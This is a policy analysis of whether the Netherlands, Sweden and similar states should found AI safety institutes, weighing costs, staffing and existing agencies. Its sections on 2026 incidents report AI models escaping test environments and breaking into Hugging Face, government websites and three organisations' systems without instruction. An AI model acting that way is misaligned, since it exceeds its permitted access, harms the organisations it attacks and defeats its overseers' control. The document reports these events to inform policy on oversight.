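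Cybersecurity agencies mostly respond to threats, whereas public research institutes can spend months on a single question. The Dutch institute TNO has given the government a good deal of advice on AI. *Verkenning van het raakvlak van cybersecurity en AI* (Brink, Gijsen and colleagues, 2024) is a 59-page study of the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, written for the economics ministry. TNO also produced a forecast of the digital future at the request of a former state secretary. Aerdts cited it in April 2026 when agreeing with experts' concerns about increasingly autonomous AI assistants. Another TNO study covered scenarios for AI safety, the rise of institutes abroad, the views of the market and existing Dutch initiatives.

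Such studies can help a minister decide what to worry about and whom to ask for help, but running a model through thousands of tasks to establish that it cannot do something dangerous is different work. TNO has plenty of technical staff who might learn to do this, but TNO (2025) also declares that the Netherlands will have "sovereign and responsible AI models" and that TNO will drive the effort. Building models is good training for testing them, but it also gives an institute an interest in how its own models compare with other people's.

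In Sweden, the Defence Research Agency (FOI) has come closer to the kind of experiment a safety institute runs. It developed a language model to help officers plan operations under time pressure and tested it in two studies with 71 participants in total, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The researchers used surveys, observation and group interviews, and concluded that language models can support tactical planning but have several limitations.

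FOI wanted to know whether the model was useful to Swedish officers. An experiment on misuse has much the same design, except that participants attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task and the researchers hope the model will not help. FOI also published an introduction to models that combine text, images and sound, which Nordic Defence Sector describes as an overview of the latest developments. FOI therefore has some staff who understand both the technology and how soldiers might use it.

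The Government of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* records an instruction to the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) to adapt its organisation so that it can study and develop emerging technologies for defence and security, and analyse and report on their consequences. This could reasonably include frontier models, but the instruction does not mention them. The plan's other measures on security and defence deal with facial recognition by the police, the protection of sensitive technology, disinformation and media literacy, and none is a programme for testing frontier models.

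RISE has more than 130 test and demonstration environments for new technologies. It would like to help build a national infrastructure for testing AI, in cooperation with Mimer, Sweden's planned "AI factory". An AI factory is a publicly supported centre that gives companies and researchers computing power and help in using it. RISE describes itself as a neutral party that could check the quality of AI systems. Its customers would mainly be Swedish organisations that want to know if a system is fit for use in a hospital or a factory, rather than developers who want their systems tested for dangerous abilities.

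Germany's DFKI is similarly strong in research, and CERTAIN works on trustworthy AI within it. Their main contribution to the question of a German institute was the concept by Baum and colleagues, a group of experts at the existing institutions who concluded that Germany needed an additional structure to connect them. Their conclusion counts against the argument that those institutions make a new one unnecessary.

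### Standards and measurement

Testing is partly a problem of measurement, and the BSI has some experience with this too. Its AIC4 criteria catalogue for AI cloud services lets professional customers assess whether a service is secure enough for their intended use. The BSI regards such catalogues as a basis for certificates, because auditors cannot certify a system without reliable criteria, methods and tools. Sweden's planned work on standards has a more commercial purpose. Its government intends to draw up an action plan to ensure that international standards promote the country's access to AI and its ability to develop it.

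The United States, which is not one of the eleven countries, has the best-known case of a measurement agency testing frontier models. It put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that began with weights and measures. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of that year, it and the British institute had jointly tested a model from each company before release. The tests covered biology and cyberattacks, among other subjects.

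NIST had a reputation for neutral technical work and no power to punish developers, which probably made it easier for companies to cooperate. This is good evidence that an existing agency can host frontier testing. However, the American government created a new unit within NIST for the task, with its own name, mandate and director, rather than assigning it to NIST's existing laboratories. The example supports putting an institute inside an existing agency more than it supports having no institute.

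### Testing a model for biological risk

A single case makes the existing agencies easier to judge. Suppose a company releases a new model, and biologists suspect it could help someone with little training produce a dangerous pathogen. The government wants to know whether they are right.

Someone first has to decide what to measure. The usual method is an "uplift" study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who have only the internet. TAB, the German parliament's office for technology assessment, reports that results are inconsistent across these studies and others in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. In a recent study, students with little or no background in biology used several language models together to answer questions and solve tasks on biological knowledge and techniques. Their results sometimes approached or surpassed those of experts.

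But answering questions about a technique is easier than carrying it out. TAB also describes a first large study in biology laboratories, in which models from mid-2025 helped undergraduates no more than ordinary internet tools did. This result offers little reassurance in December 2026, because those models are well over a year old. A government that wants current evidence would have to repeat the experiment with the new model, or at least find out how much better it is than the old ones. It would need biologists, suitable laboratories, test questions that it can keep secret, and access to the model without all its safeguards.

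In the Netherlands, the suspicion would probably reach the Biosecurity Office of RIVM, the national institute for public health. *Biosecurity op het lab* (Vennis and Bleijs, 2025) defines biosecurity as the protection of pathogens, toxins and sensitive technologies against theft, misuse and deliberate release. Sensitive technologies are those covered by the relevant treaties or by national control lists, such as lists of goods with both civilian and military uses. RIVM's specialists could therefore say which of the model's answers would worry them. But a general-purpose language model fits badly into a framework designed for laboratories and their equipment, and the definition does not give RIVM a duty to test one.

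The intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, have cleared staff and could investigate whether anyone is likely to misuse the model, but they might find it hard to evaluate the model itself. On 21 September 2026, their oversight committee, CTIVD, concluded in *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* that their use of AI and automated data analysis was growing faster than the accompanying rules, safeguards and knowledge of AI. This finding concerns the AI that the services use in their own work, not their ability to test other people's models, but it weakens the assumption that a secret service with cleared staff also has the right expertise.

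TNO could probably do more of the practical work, since it researches defence against chemical and biological weapons. A ministry would have to commission the test, pay for it and decide which other organisations should help. In 2026, Parliament pointed out to Aerdts that the Netherlands had no independent capacity to assess or test frontier models. Aerdts referred to the study of a possible institute and did not name an existing agency that could do the work.

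If TNO accepted the task, it would still need adequate access to the model. Its researchers could ask dangerous questions through an ordinary customer account, but the model would probably refuse to answer. A refusal would show that a safeguard worked for that question, but not what the model could explain to someone who got around it. To investigate this, TNO would need the developer's cooperation, or the AI Office would have to use its power to evaluate the model. Even if the Office did so, its findings might not reach RIVM or the AIVD. These problems of access and reporting add to the initial problem that nobody in the Netherlands has to take charge.

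Sweden is in a better position. Nordic Defence Sector reports that FOI is the national expert authority on biological weapons. FOI also has a division for protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The government asked it to map Sweden's capabilities and risks in biotechnology, and according to Nordic Defence Sector, the resulting assessment for the defence ministry stressed that civilian advances in the field can have military uses. FOI has also developed a language model and tested it with officers. A biologist there who has concerns about a model can therefore ask colleagues who know how such models work, without first negotiating an agreement between two ministries.

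FOI's instruction to analyse the consequences of emerging technologies would probably allow it to begin. Its findings would depend on how the developer has released the model. If the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour) are available to download, FOI can run the model on its own secure computers and train away many of the safeguards. Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that openly available models are approaching the most advanced ones, so this could be useful for more than obsolete models. FOI could do this work without anyone's permission if it had enough specialists and computing power.

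FOI faces the same obstacle as TNO with a closed model, because neither country has a right to see the model before its release. It can test the version that customers use, ask the developer for more access, or hope that the AI Office investigates. But Sweden could repair much of its chain with a clear order to FOI, money for a permanent team, and an access agreement with the main developers. FOI would then contain something close to a small safety institute. Sweden is the best example in favour of using existing agencies, and these changes would cost less than starting from nothing.

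### The parts that nobody covers

A cybersecurity agency will naturally look for cyber risks. In December 2024, the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the national counter-terrorism coordinator published a joint analysis of AI and national security. According to *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (Nicolaï, 2026), they thought that autonomous AI capable of gaining control over people did not pose a threat for the time being. They expected AI to affect national security mainly through people who deliberately misuse it.

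In September 2026, the Dutch senator Nicolaï asked whether the government had revised this view after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident does not refute the analysis, because it falls far short of an AI system gaining control over people. But it shows that a model can cause harm without an attacker who intends it, and a service accustomed to spies and criminals may be slow to consider such cases.

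The BSI could answer that its AI centre has never confined itself to cyberattacks, and the NCSC could add that it makes sense to start with hacking because the danger from AI is currently easiest to see there. Both replies have some merit. But RISE, which opposed a Swedish institute, insists on keeping AI safety and cybersecurity apart because they raise different questions and need different experts. RISE says AI safety work includes preventing misuse and keeping systems from overstepping their purpose. A government that accepts this distinction cannot leave all of AI safety to its cybersecurity agency, though it might combine that agency with one like FOI.

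The more serious difficulty is who would combine them. Nicolaï asked five members of the government, each responsible for part of the answer, which Dutch and European bodies have the power to detect, investigate, limit and immediately stop a dangerous autonomous system. In Sweden, RISE complains that it is unclear how responsibility for test environments is divided. An agency may do its own part well and assume that another is dealing with a risk that neither is responsible for.

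The Dutch government has already had trouble finding an existing body to do the task. After a parliamentary motion in September 2025 called for an independent AI council, the cabinet considered giving the role to a council planned as part of its digitalisation strategy, but then decided not to set up that council formally. According to Van Weel and Aerdts, the study of a safety institute is one of the alternatives that followed. A Delta Institute initiative would create an "AI Impact and Safety Institute" to inform politicians about the social effects of AI. In June, however, the Tweede Kamer received confirmation that the state had reserved no money for the plan that includes this initiative.

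Defenders of existing agencies reply that better coordination would be enough. The seven Dutch organisations behind the September warning agreed on a common message without a new institute. France has taken coordination much further. In early 2025, it linked its cybersecurity agency, its computer science institute, its national metrology laboratory and a government team of data specialists in a body called INESIA, which has no separate legal identity and looks rather like Baum's roof.

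Coordination of this kind saves money and keeps experts where they are. It also makes the distinction between relying on existing agencies and having an institute less clear, because France counts as a country with an institute. Prime Minister Rob Jetten included France among the countries that already have one when he said he wanted one for the Netherlands too. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported on 17 September that he would prefer to set it up with France, Britain and Germany. A coordinating body needs most of what makes an institute dedicated if it is to decide which models to test, hire people and make agreements with developers. If it has none of those features, each agency can still put its other work first.

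Developers may still be guarded with an agency that can punish them, a worry Pralle and colleagues raised about Germany. This worry applies to the BSI and even more to Italy's cybersecurity agency, which supervises AI systems directly. It applies much less to FOI, TNO and RISE, which are research bodies. But an American company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to TNO, which wants to help build Dutch alternatives to such models, or to RISE, which helps Swedish companies develop their own AI. Strict rules on who may see the model could reduce this concern. FOI may be the easiest of the three to trust with commercial secrets, though a developer would have to accept a tester that works for the Swedish armed forces.

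## The view that public money should go to building and using AI

Even a small testing team at an existing agency needs money, and a government can reasonably ask whether that money would do more good elsewhere. The leading models come from American and Chinese companies, so a Swedish or Dutch team would be testing foreign products. On this view, a country without a frontier developer gains more from buying computing power, training people and using AI in its companies and hospitals.

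### Weakness in AI as a security risk

In December 2023, the Swedish government appointed an AI commission led by Carl-Henric Svanberg, a company chairman. It reported in November 2024, seven months early, because its members thought the matter urgent. In its roadmap, the AI Commission (2024) argues that most of AI's value arises where people use it, usually through American platforms. A country can therefore gain a great deal from models it did not build if it has the computers, data and skills to use them.

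The fuller version of the Swedish AI Commission's report (AI-kommissionen, 2025) cites two estimates of the gain. Implement Consulting Group calculated that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's annual GDP by about 9% within ten years, but by only 2% if adoption were delayed. Sweden's digital government agency and McKinsey estimated in 2020 that AI could save the public sector 140 billion kronor (SEK) a year, about 5% of public spending. Both estimates are rough, and Google, which sells AI, paid for the first. But even a hundredth of the second would be SEK 1.4 billion a year, far more than anyone has proposed spending on a Swedish institute.

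The commission thought Sweden was missing this opportunity. In one year, the country had fallen from 17th to 25th place in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, and it came 57th of 83 countries for government strategy.

The commission also sees weakness in AI as a danger to national security. Most of the world's computing power is in the United States, China and a few European countries, and three American companies control two thirds of the European cloud market. During the pandemic, allies competed for vaccines and protective equipment, and the commission fears they might compete for computing power in another crisis. Armed forces and police without good AI would be at a disadvantage against opponents who have it. A laboratory that tests American models would not solve these problems.

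This is a good case for building capacity, but a weaker one against testing. The commission warns that organisations may come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot return to manual work when it fails. A state that puts foreign models into its tax agency and hospitals has more reason to know their faults. The commission, which made the fullest case for building and using AI, also proposed a safety institute in the same roadmap. It wanted the government to treat its proposals as a whole, because carrying out half of them would not bring half the benefit.

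### The institute that the commission proposed

The institute was one of 75 proposals. The English translation calls it an institute for "AI security", but the Swedish word *säkerhet* means both safety and security, and the commission meant both. The institute would be an independent authority near KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, and Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre for cybersecurity research and education based there.

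The institute would mainly conduct and promote research on the risks of AI. It would publish a yearly report on the most important risks, write guidelines, and work with similar institutes abroad and with the large AI developers. An expert council would include the signals intelligence agency, the armed forces, the security service, universities and companies. The commission discussed whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, and it also wanted the institute to point out when a supposed risk was imaginary or exaggerated.

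This institute would have had its own mandate, staff and budget, but evaluating frontier models may not have been its main task. The commission wanted it to be able to host a testing laboratory, but placed the laboratory under its proposed investment in computing power and did not say which models the laboratory would test.

The commission asked for SEK 30 million a year to run the institute, plus SEK 50 million for a research fund. The fund appears to be a single payment, because the budget for all the security proposals falls by exactly that amount after the first year. If so, the institute and its fund would cost SEK 350 million over ten years, about 2% of the SEK 16.7 billion that the commission wanted for its whole programme.

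### Who supported it and who did not

The government asked for comments in 2025, and the replies fairly closely matched the interests of the organisations that sent them. KTH's *Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025) supported both the institute and the fund, which would have been located near KTH. The Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar), which counters foreign disinformation, was to have a seat on the expert council. Its *Remissvar på SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* welcomed the institute as a way to understand AI better and make society more resilient.

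The opponents were two state research bodies that already did related work. RISE preferred a research programme with a large part for itself. In its *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), the Defence Research Agency (FOI) advised against a new authority and wanted the government to strengthen FOI's research and give it a leading role. It complained that the commission had not mentioned its work, so the proposals might waste public money by overlooking what already existed. It also thought that a body doing research should not hand out research grants in the same field, and that the fund belonged with established funding agencies. That seems right, regardless of FOI's interest in the matter.

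Neither opponent thought the work unnecessary. FOI agreed that AI safety is ultimately a task for public authorities, and RISE said that it gets a lot of media attention but very little money anywhere in the world. Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, wanted the commission to go further. Its *Yttrande angående betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* criticised the roadmap for lacking a deep analysis of global AI risks and of the part Sweden could play in international safety work.

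The reply closest to the build-and-use view came from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, which has about 160 partners in business, research and government. In its *Remissvar för SOU 2022:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), the centre argues that Sweden can create the most value by applying AI. It commented only on proposals in its own field and did not discuss the institute, although its managing director, Martin Svensson, had sat on the commission that proposed it.

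### The 2026 budget and the strategy

In September 2025, the Swedish government announced a package for AI and data in its 2026 budget. The package came to SEK 479 million in 2026 and about SEK 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030, according to *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025), a commentary by the technology industry association TechSverige.

Erik Slottner, the minister responsible, listed the contents on 6 October in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (Slottner, 2025). They included an "AI workshop", where public bodies will develop and share AI tools, and the AI factory Mimer. There was also money for a sandbox to try out AI under legal guidance, for AI in health care, and for the national library and archives. The remaining items were meant to make public data easier to find and share. The list did not include a safety institute.

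Rashid Farivar, a member of parliament for the Sweden Democrats, also asked Slottner which of the 75 proposals the government considered less urgent. In Finansdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:219 av Rashid Farivar (SD)*, Slottner began with the proposals the government had already taken up, including research clusters and graduate schools for AI.

The strategy followed on 20 February 2026. The government wants Sweden to be among the world's top ten countries in AI and the Nordic region to become a global leader, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026). In the foreword to the full strategy, the Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026), Slottner and the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, write that applying the brake "has never been a recipe for success". The rest of the document is mostly about computing power, data,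 skills, simpler rules and the use of AI in public services. The AI workshop is to be fully operational in 2030, and the government would like Sweden to host one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are much larger computing centres.

Neither the strategy nor its attached action plan includes a safety institute, and the Government of Sweden does not reject the proposal or explain the omission in either document. The strategy mentions "AI model verification" only in a list of things that AI creates demand for and dependence on. In the action plan, the government says its measures cover major parts of the commission's proposals, but it does not list the parts it left out. The government may have accepted FOI's advice, since the plan includes FOI's task of studying emerging technologies, but it does not link the task to that advice.

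Lack of money is not a convincing explanation for dropping the institute in the form the commission proposed. The government gave SEK 25 million in 2026 to Polar Connect, a project to lay a data cable through the Arctic, and expects to give it SEK 30 million in 2027. Each amount is about what the institute would have cost to run. The innovation agency Vinnova must also spend at least SEK 570 million in 2026 on a digitalisation programme that includes AI for industry.

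Supporters of building AI also got less than they wanted. The commission had asked for SEK 2.8 billion in the first year, almost six times the 2026 package, although the government also funds some AI research outside that package. RISE pointed out that Finland's AI factory was ten times the size of Mimer. When the strategy appeared, AI Sweden (2026) welcomed its goals but thought they would require "powerful investment".

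### Sweden since the strategy

The government has since given some of the work to its signals intelligence agency, FRA. On 9 July 2026, it instructed FRA to coordinate Sweden's defence against AI-driven cyber threats through the national cybersecurity centre. The decision, Försvarsdepartementet's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), also made FRA the national contact point for companies that make advanced AI models. The centre had to report orally to the government by 13 November, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NCSC receives mandate to coordinate cybersecurity linked to AI*.

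In September, FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces received a joint task to develop AI to defend against cyberattacks. Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats* reports that they must do this within their existing budgets and deliver a final report in January 2027.

These decisions bring Sweden closer to relying on existing agencies. Developers now have a contact point in Stockholm, which most countries without an institute do not offer. But the tasks concern cyberattacks, and the contact point is not required to do any testing. FRA handles contact with developers, while the expertise on biological weapons is at FOI. The government has announced no plan to revive the commission's institute.

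### Dutch spending

The Dutch cabinet is still considering whether to found an institute, but in November 2026 it announced €120 million for a European project to build AI, starting in 2027. It presented the funding as part of an independent Dutch course on AI, with much the same worry about foreign suppliers that appears in the Swedish roadmap.

However, the Dutch state has reserved no money for a Dutch institute in ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres. Such an institute would strengthen the country's AI sector by training people that both builders and testers need. Caution about funding new institutes of any kind therefore explains the Dutch choices at least as well as a deliberate preference for building over testing.

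### What an institute would cost

Britain's institute has a budget of £66 million a year. The Dutch economy is about a third of the size of Britain's, Sweden's about a sixth and New Zealand's about a fifteenth. An institute funded at the same share of GDP would cost £22 million a year in the Netherlands, £11 million in Sweden and £4.4 million in New Zealand. These figures would be somewhat higher if the British institute uses public supercomputers that other budgets pay for.

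But an institute also has a minimum size. It needs people who know about cyberattacks, biology and the behaviour of the models, and others to write and maintain the testing software. If this takes 20 to 50 specialists, each costing £200,000 a year including pension, office and support, staff would cost £4 million to £10 million a year. Another £2 million to £5 million for computing, use of the models and secure premises would bring the total to between £6 million and £15 million. These figures rest on assumptions, but they give an idea of the scale.

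The table converts both calculations at roughly €1.15, SEK 12.5 and NZ$2.30 to the pound.

| Country | British budget scaled by GDP, per year | Team of 20 to 50 with computing, per year | AI spending for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €25 million | €7–17 million | €120 million for one European project from 2027 |
| Sweden | SEK 140 million | SEK 75–190 million | SEK 479 million in 2026, then about SEK 500 million a year |
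| New Zealand | NZ$10 million | NZ$14–35 million | No comparable total found |

The Netherlands could afford an institute quite easily. If it spread the €120 million for the European project over five years, it would spend €24 million a year, about the cost of an institute on the British scale. A minimum team would cost less, even at the upper end of the range.

In Sweden, a minimum team would take between 15% and 38% of the yearly AI and data package, enough to affect others hoping for money from it. But even at the upper figure, the team would cost less than 0.01% of Sweden's public spending, which is around SEK 2,800 billion going by the 2020 savings estimate. Sweden can afford an institute if the government wants one, but it would have to find new money or cut other spending.

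The calculation also shows that the commission asked for too little. At these rates, SEK 30 million would pay for twelve specialists and leave nothing for computing. Relative to GDP, it is about a fifth of what Britain spends. The money would go further at ordinary Swedish research salaries, but the institute would have to compete with AI companies for staff while paying much less. It might have produced useful research and a good yearly report but been unable to test each new frontier model properly.

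New Zealand has the strongest case that an institute would cost too much. Even the smallest team in this calculation would cost more than the British institute's budget scaled to New Zealand's size, and the largest would cost more than three times that scaled budget. A small country can't divide specialist posts to match its size, so New Zealand would pay proportionally more than Britain for a much smaller institute, though the amounts are still modest for a rich state.

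If each specialist cost £500,000, which some could probably earn at a frontier company, the estimated total would rise to between £12 million and £30 million. Even the smallest team would then cost Sweden at least its proportional share of the British budget. The Netherlands could still pay for a moderate-sized team within its share.

### The shortage of people

A small state can reply that none of this matters if it cannot find the specialists. The Swedish commission wanted the country to produce 600 doctoral graduates with AI expertise over ten years, or 60 a year. A team of 20 to 50 would equal a third to five-sixths of one year's graduates, few of whom would have studied anything close to the testing of frontier models. FOI also points to the need for researchers who meet the requirements for defence and security work. An institute that handles secret material could not simply recruit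 abroad to fill the gaps.

Pay scales make the shortage worse. KTH doubted that the AI workshop could succeed under the tax and social insurance agencies, which had been chosen to run it. It thought the work would need a world-class team, comparable to those at Meta and Google that built the standard machine learning software, and that neither agency could offer the necessary salaries or research environment. A safety institute on ordinary civil service pay would have the same problem. Britain dealt with it by paying its researchers more than other civil servants, so the apparent shortage of people is partly a result of what governments choose to pay.

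The shortage also affects the projects that the government did fund. The AI workshop, Mimer and the new research clusters all need people who understand large models, and a specialist who joins one is unavailable to the others. If such people are scarce, a government has to decide where each is most useful, and it cannot assume that this is always in building AI. KTH warned about the workshop's staffing and still supported the institute, though it expected to have the institute next door.

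The smallest countries may do better to share specialists than to compete for them. At the lower rate, New Zealand could pay for four specialists to work in another country's institute for about NZ$2 million a year. They would learn how frontier testing is done and could advise their government when it was worried about a new model. The host would have to agree to let them share what they found.

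## The view that catastrophic risk is too speculative to organise around

A government may have the money and the people for a testing institute but still think the dangers it would study are too remote to justify one. Part of the British institute's work concerns events that have never happened, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. Sceptics of this work make three different claims, often together.

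This view covers three claims. The first is that extreme events are very improbable. The second is that the evidence about them is too thin to guide spending, however probable they are. The third is that governments should deal first with the harms AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and disinformation. A minister can believe any one of these without the others. The first two are hard to reconcile, because someone who thinks the evidence is too thin to support an estimate has little basis for saying that the probability is very low.

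### Who has called catastrophe improbable

Although it proposed a safety institute, the Swedish AI commission regretted in its November 2024 roadmap that public debate dwelt on speculative risks of very low probability. Part of its concern was that worry slows the use of AI. In its impact assessment, it complained that Swedish organisations avoid the technology for fear of making mistakes, and it wanted public education to address people's anxieties as well as teach them about the risks. The danger it stressed there was malicious use, to which it thought a poorly informed public would be more exposed.

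The clearest official statement is the joint Dutch assessment of December 2024, in which the intelligence services and the counter-terrorism coordinator saw no threat for the time being from AI that could gain control over people. Nicolaï quotes them as calling the chance that such AI would affect national security "very small". They were judging an extreme scenario and left open how likely an AI system was to do lesser damage on its own.

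A year later, the cabinet cited a different finding from the same analysis, that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the country. The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025) also described the United States and China as racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The ministers discussed this race as a contest for power between states.

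The lack of an institute in other countries does not show that their governments share this scepticism. Italy and Switzerland, like the Netherlands, signed the Bletchley declaration of 2023, which accepts that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Switzerland and New Zealand have chosen to rely mainly on existing or sector-specific laws, but a government could make that choice whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

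### Why a low probability does not settle the matter

An institute can be worth its cost even if the disaster it guards against is unlikely. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the fraction by which the institute reduces that probability. The institute pays for itself if *p × r × L* exceeds its yearly cost.

Suppose a Dutch institute costs €15 million a year and reduces the chance of a disaster by 1%. If the disaster would cost the country €50 billion, the institute breaks even when the yearly probability is 3%. If it would cost €5 trillion, about four years of Dutch economic output, a probability of 0.03% is enough. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why calling the probability "very small" is not enough to rule out an institute.

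A sceptic has better grounds to question *r*. A small team in The Hague could warn Dutch hospitals about a model that is good at hacking, but it would have much less influence on whether an American company loses control of a model in its own laboratory. If the team reduced the chance of the €5 trillion disaster by only 0.01%, the break-even probability would rise back to 3%. Officials are also right to distrust the formula because it can justify almost any expense if the imagined loss is large enough, even when *p* and *r* are both guesses.

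### Waiting for better evidence

The Dutch cabinet's position in June 2026 was closer to the claim about thin evidence. A parliamentary committee had asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. In answers the Tweede Kamer received on 16 June, the cabinet said it expected AI to improve step by step and thought nobody could foresee exactly what would change. It therefore did not plan for one particular scenario, but would follow developments closely and base its response on the effects that emerged. It added that the law sets no limit beyond which AI development is forbidden, although the EU can adjust the AI Act's risk categories.

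This approach is reasonable for gradual changes. In the same answers, the cabinet said it did not expect a structural rise in unemployment, because earlier automation had not caused one, and promised to adjust its policy if necessary. If the cabinet is wrong, the rise will appear in the unemployment statistics and the government will have some time to respond. It would have much less time if a new model suddenly made it easy to attack water companies, and none if the damage were irreversible.

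Following developments closely also requires people who can assess what a new model can do. A government that will not plan around any one scenario has good reason to pay for that expertise, because it does not yet know which risks to prepare for. Limited evidence is therefore a better argument against an expensive programme built around one feared event than against a modest team that gathers evidence.

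### Putting present harms first

The case for starting with present harms does not depend on any forecast, because fraud and biased decisions already have victims and governments know some of the remedies. The Dutch tax authority, for example, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system that used nationality.

The Dutch state now has a public register of the algorithms it uses and a method for assessing their effects on human rights. The government says the Netherlands is also among the first countries to try out a Council of Europe method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The cabinet has built much more to address harms of this kind than to test frontier models, though it has not said that this work must take priority over extreme risks.

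An institute for frontier models would contribute little to such work. To find out whether a benefits system discriminates, an inspector needs access to that system and the records of the people it has assessed, and the AI Act assigns this kind of supervision to national authorities. If those authorities are short of staff, a government could reasonably fund them first. But it would be choosing between two useful things, and its choice would not be evidence about whether the extreme risks are real.

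The two kinds of harm also overlap. A test of how well a model can hack is relevant to both ordinary crime and any future catastrophe. In *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (April 2026), Aerdts shared experts' concerns about increasingly autonomous AI assistants, including the question of human control. An assistant that deletes its owner's files against instructions is a consumer problem today and a minor case of the failure that people fear in more capable systems.

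### The incidents of 2026

By the autumn, members of five Dutch parties had raised the subject in parliament. On 19 August, El Boujdaini and Zwinkels (2026), in *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini (D66) en Zwinkels (CDA)*, raised the case of three Anthropic models that had broken into the systems of three organisations. A configuration error had given the models internet access during safety tests, and they had then broken in on their own initiative. The two members asked whether any of the organisations were Dutch and whether anyone had informed them.

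Stoffer, a member for the orthodox Protestant SGP, followed on 10 September with questions prompted by warnings from inside the industry. One Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and another employee thought there was a chance that AI would exterminate humanity. On 25 September, Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked whether the 2024 assessment still stood.

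Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, raised the future of AI in the year's main political debate. EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reported on 26 September that politicians had dismissed his concerns a week before news broke that OpenAI's models had tried to break into American government websites without instructions from their developers. Britain's institute also had a testing incident in July.

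Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe from a handful of break-ins, but these events make it much harder for sceptics to say that there is nothing to study. Nicolaï could cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. In 2024, a Dutch official would have found far less documentation of such cases.

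The services' other forecast, that deliberate misuse would matter most, has been more accurate. The joint Dutch warning of September 2026 about cyberattacks is consistent with it, but the break-ins are not.

### The government's replies

State secretary Aerdts answered the members' questions about the break-ins on 5 October, in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* (2026). Three weeks later, Aerdts replied to Stoffer in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (2026), also on behalf of the minister of justice and security. The justice minister's involvement suggests that the cabinet no longer regarded advanced AI as a matter for the economics ministry alone.

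On 6 November, the Dutch cabinet set out its general view of AI in the *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The document opens by stating that AI could profoundly change national security, the economy and the labour market, and that this change is already well under way. Gore-Langton describes it as a 28-page letter that aims to benefit from AI, limit reliance on foreign powers and strengthen national security.

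This language is more urgent than the cabinet's in June, but a state can worry about AI and national security without expecting a model to escape control. As of early December, there was no known revision of the 2024 assessment or reply to Nicolaï, so the assessment remains the services' last known public judgement on the question.

### A threat without a culprit

The assumption that danger comes from hostile people affects legislation as well as budgets. The Dutch government is consulting on a new law for the intelligence services, and Nicolaï points out that the draft defines much of their work in terms of people and organisations. The AIVD would investigate those whose aims or activities give serious reason to suspect that they endanger the democratic order or the security of the state. Nicolaï asks who would be investigated if a model did damage that nobody intended. It might be the company,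 its directors, the developers, the model itself or the computers it runs on.

The AIVD's definition may be wide enough, because it covers dangerous activities as well as dangerous aims. A company that runs a powerful model with poor safeguards is carrying out an activity. The difficulty is greater for the military service, MIVD. One of its proposed tasks is to help prevent activities intended to harm the security or readiness of the armed forces. If an AI agent entered a military network while working on a harmless assignment, there might be no such intention.

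The draft also allows an urgent investigation into an unforeseen threat. Nicolaï asks whether the services could use this provision if an AI system unexpectedly began to attack vital infrastructure, or whether the case would still have to fall under one of their ordinary tasks. Parliament could settle this with a few words in the law without believing that such an attack was likely, since emergency powers are meant for unlikely events.

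### An institute for people who doubt catastrophe

Support for an institute does not require belief in catastrophe either, since a government may want to know how well the next model can hack. Prime Minister Jetten responded favourably to the idea of a Dutch institute in the same week that Dassen found so little sympathy. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) places his response in the context of growing concern about security risks, and reports that the Netherlands planned talks with like-minded countries on stricter international rules.

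Sceptics also have reason to support testing, because it can produce the evidence they need, such as the biology laboratory study that found no extra benefit from mid-2025 models. Without such tests, a government has to choose between the companies' warnings and its own intuitions. The Swedish commission recognised this and wanted its institute to identify exaggerated risks as well as real ones.

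### Finding what one is paid to find

A sceptic may still object that a safety institute will look for the risks it was founded to find. Many of its staff will have joined because they were worried about those risks, and its budget will be easier to defend after an alarming result than after several years of reassuring ones.

The method of testing adds to the problem because evaluators look for a model's best performance. If the model fails at a dangerous task, they can always suspect that they did not try hard enough, so only a success is conclusive. The results also show ministers only what a model can do in favourable conditions, not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. A report that confuses the two will overstate the risk even if every measurement in it is correct.

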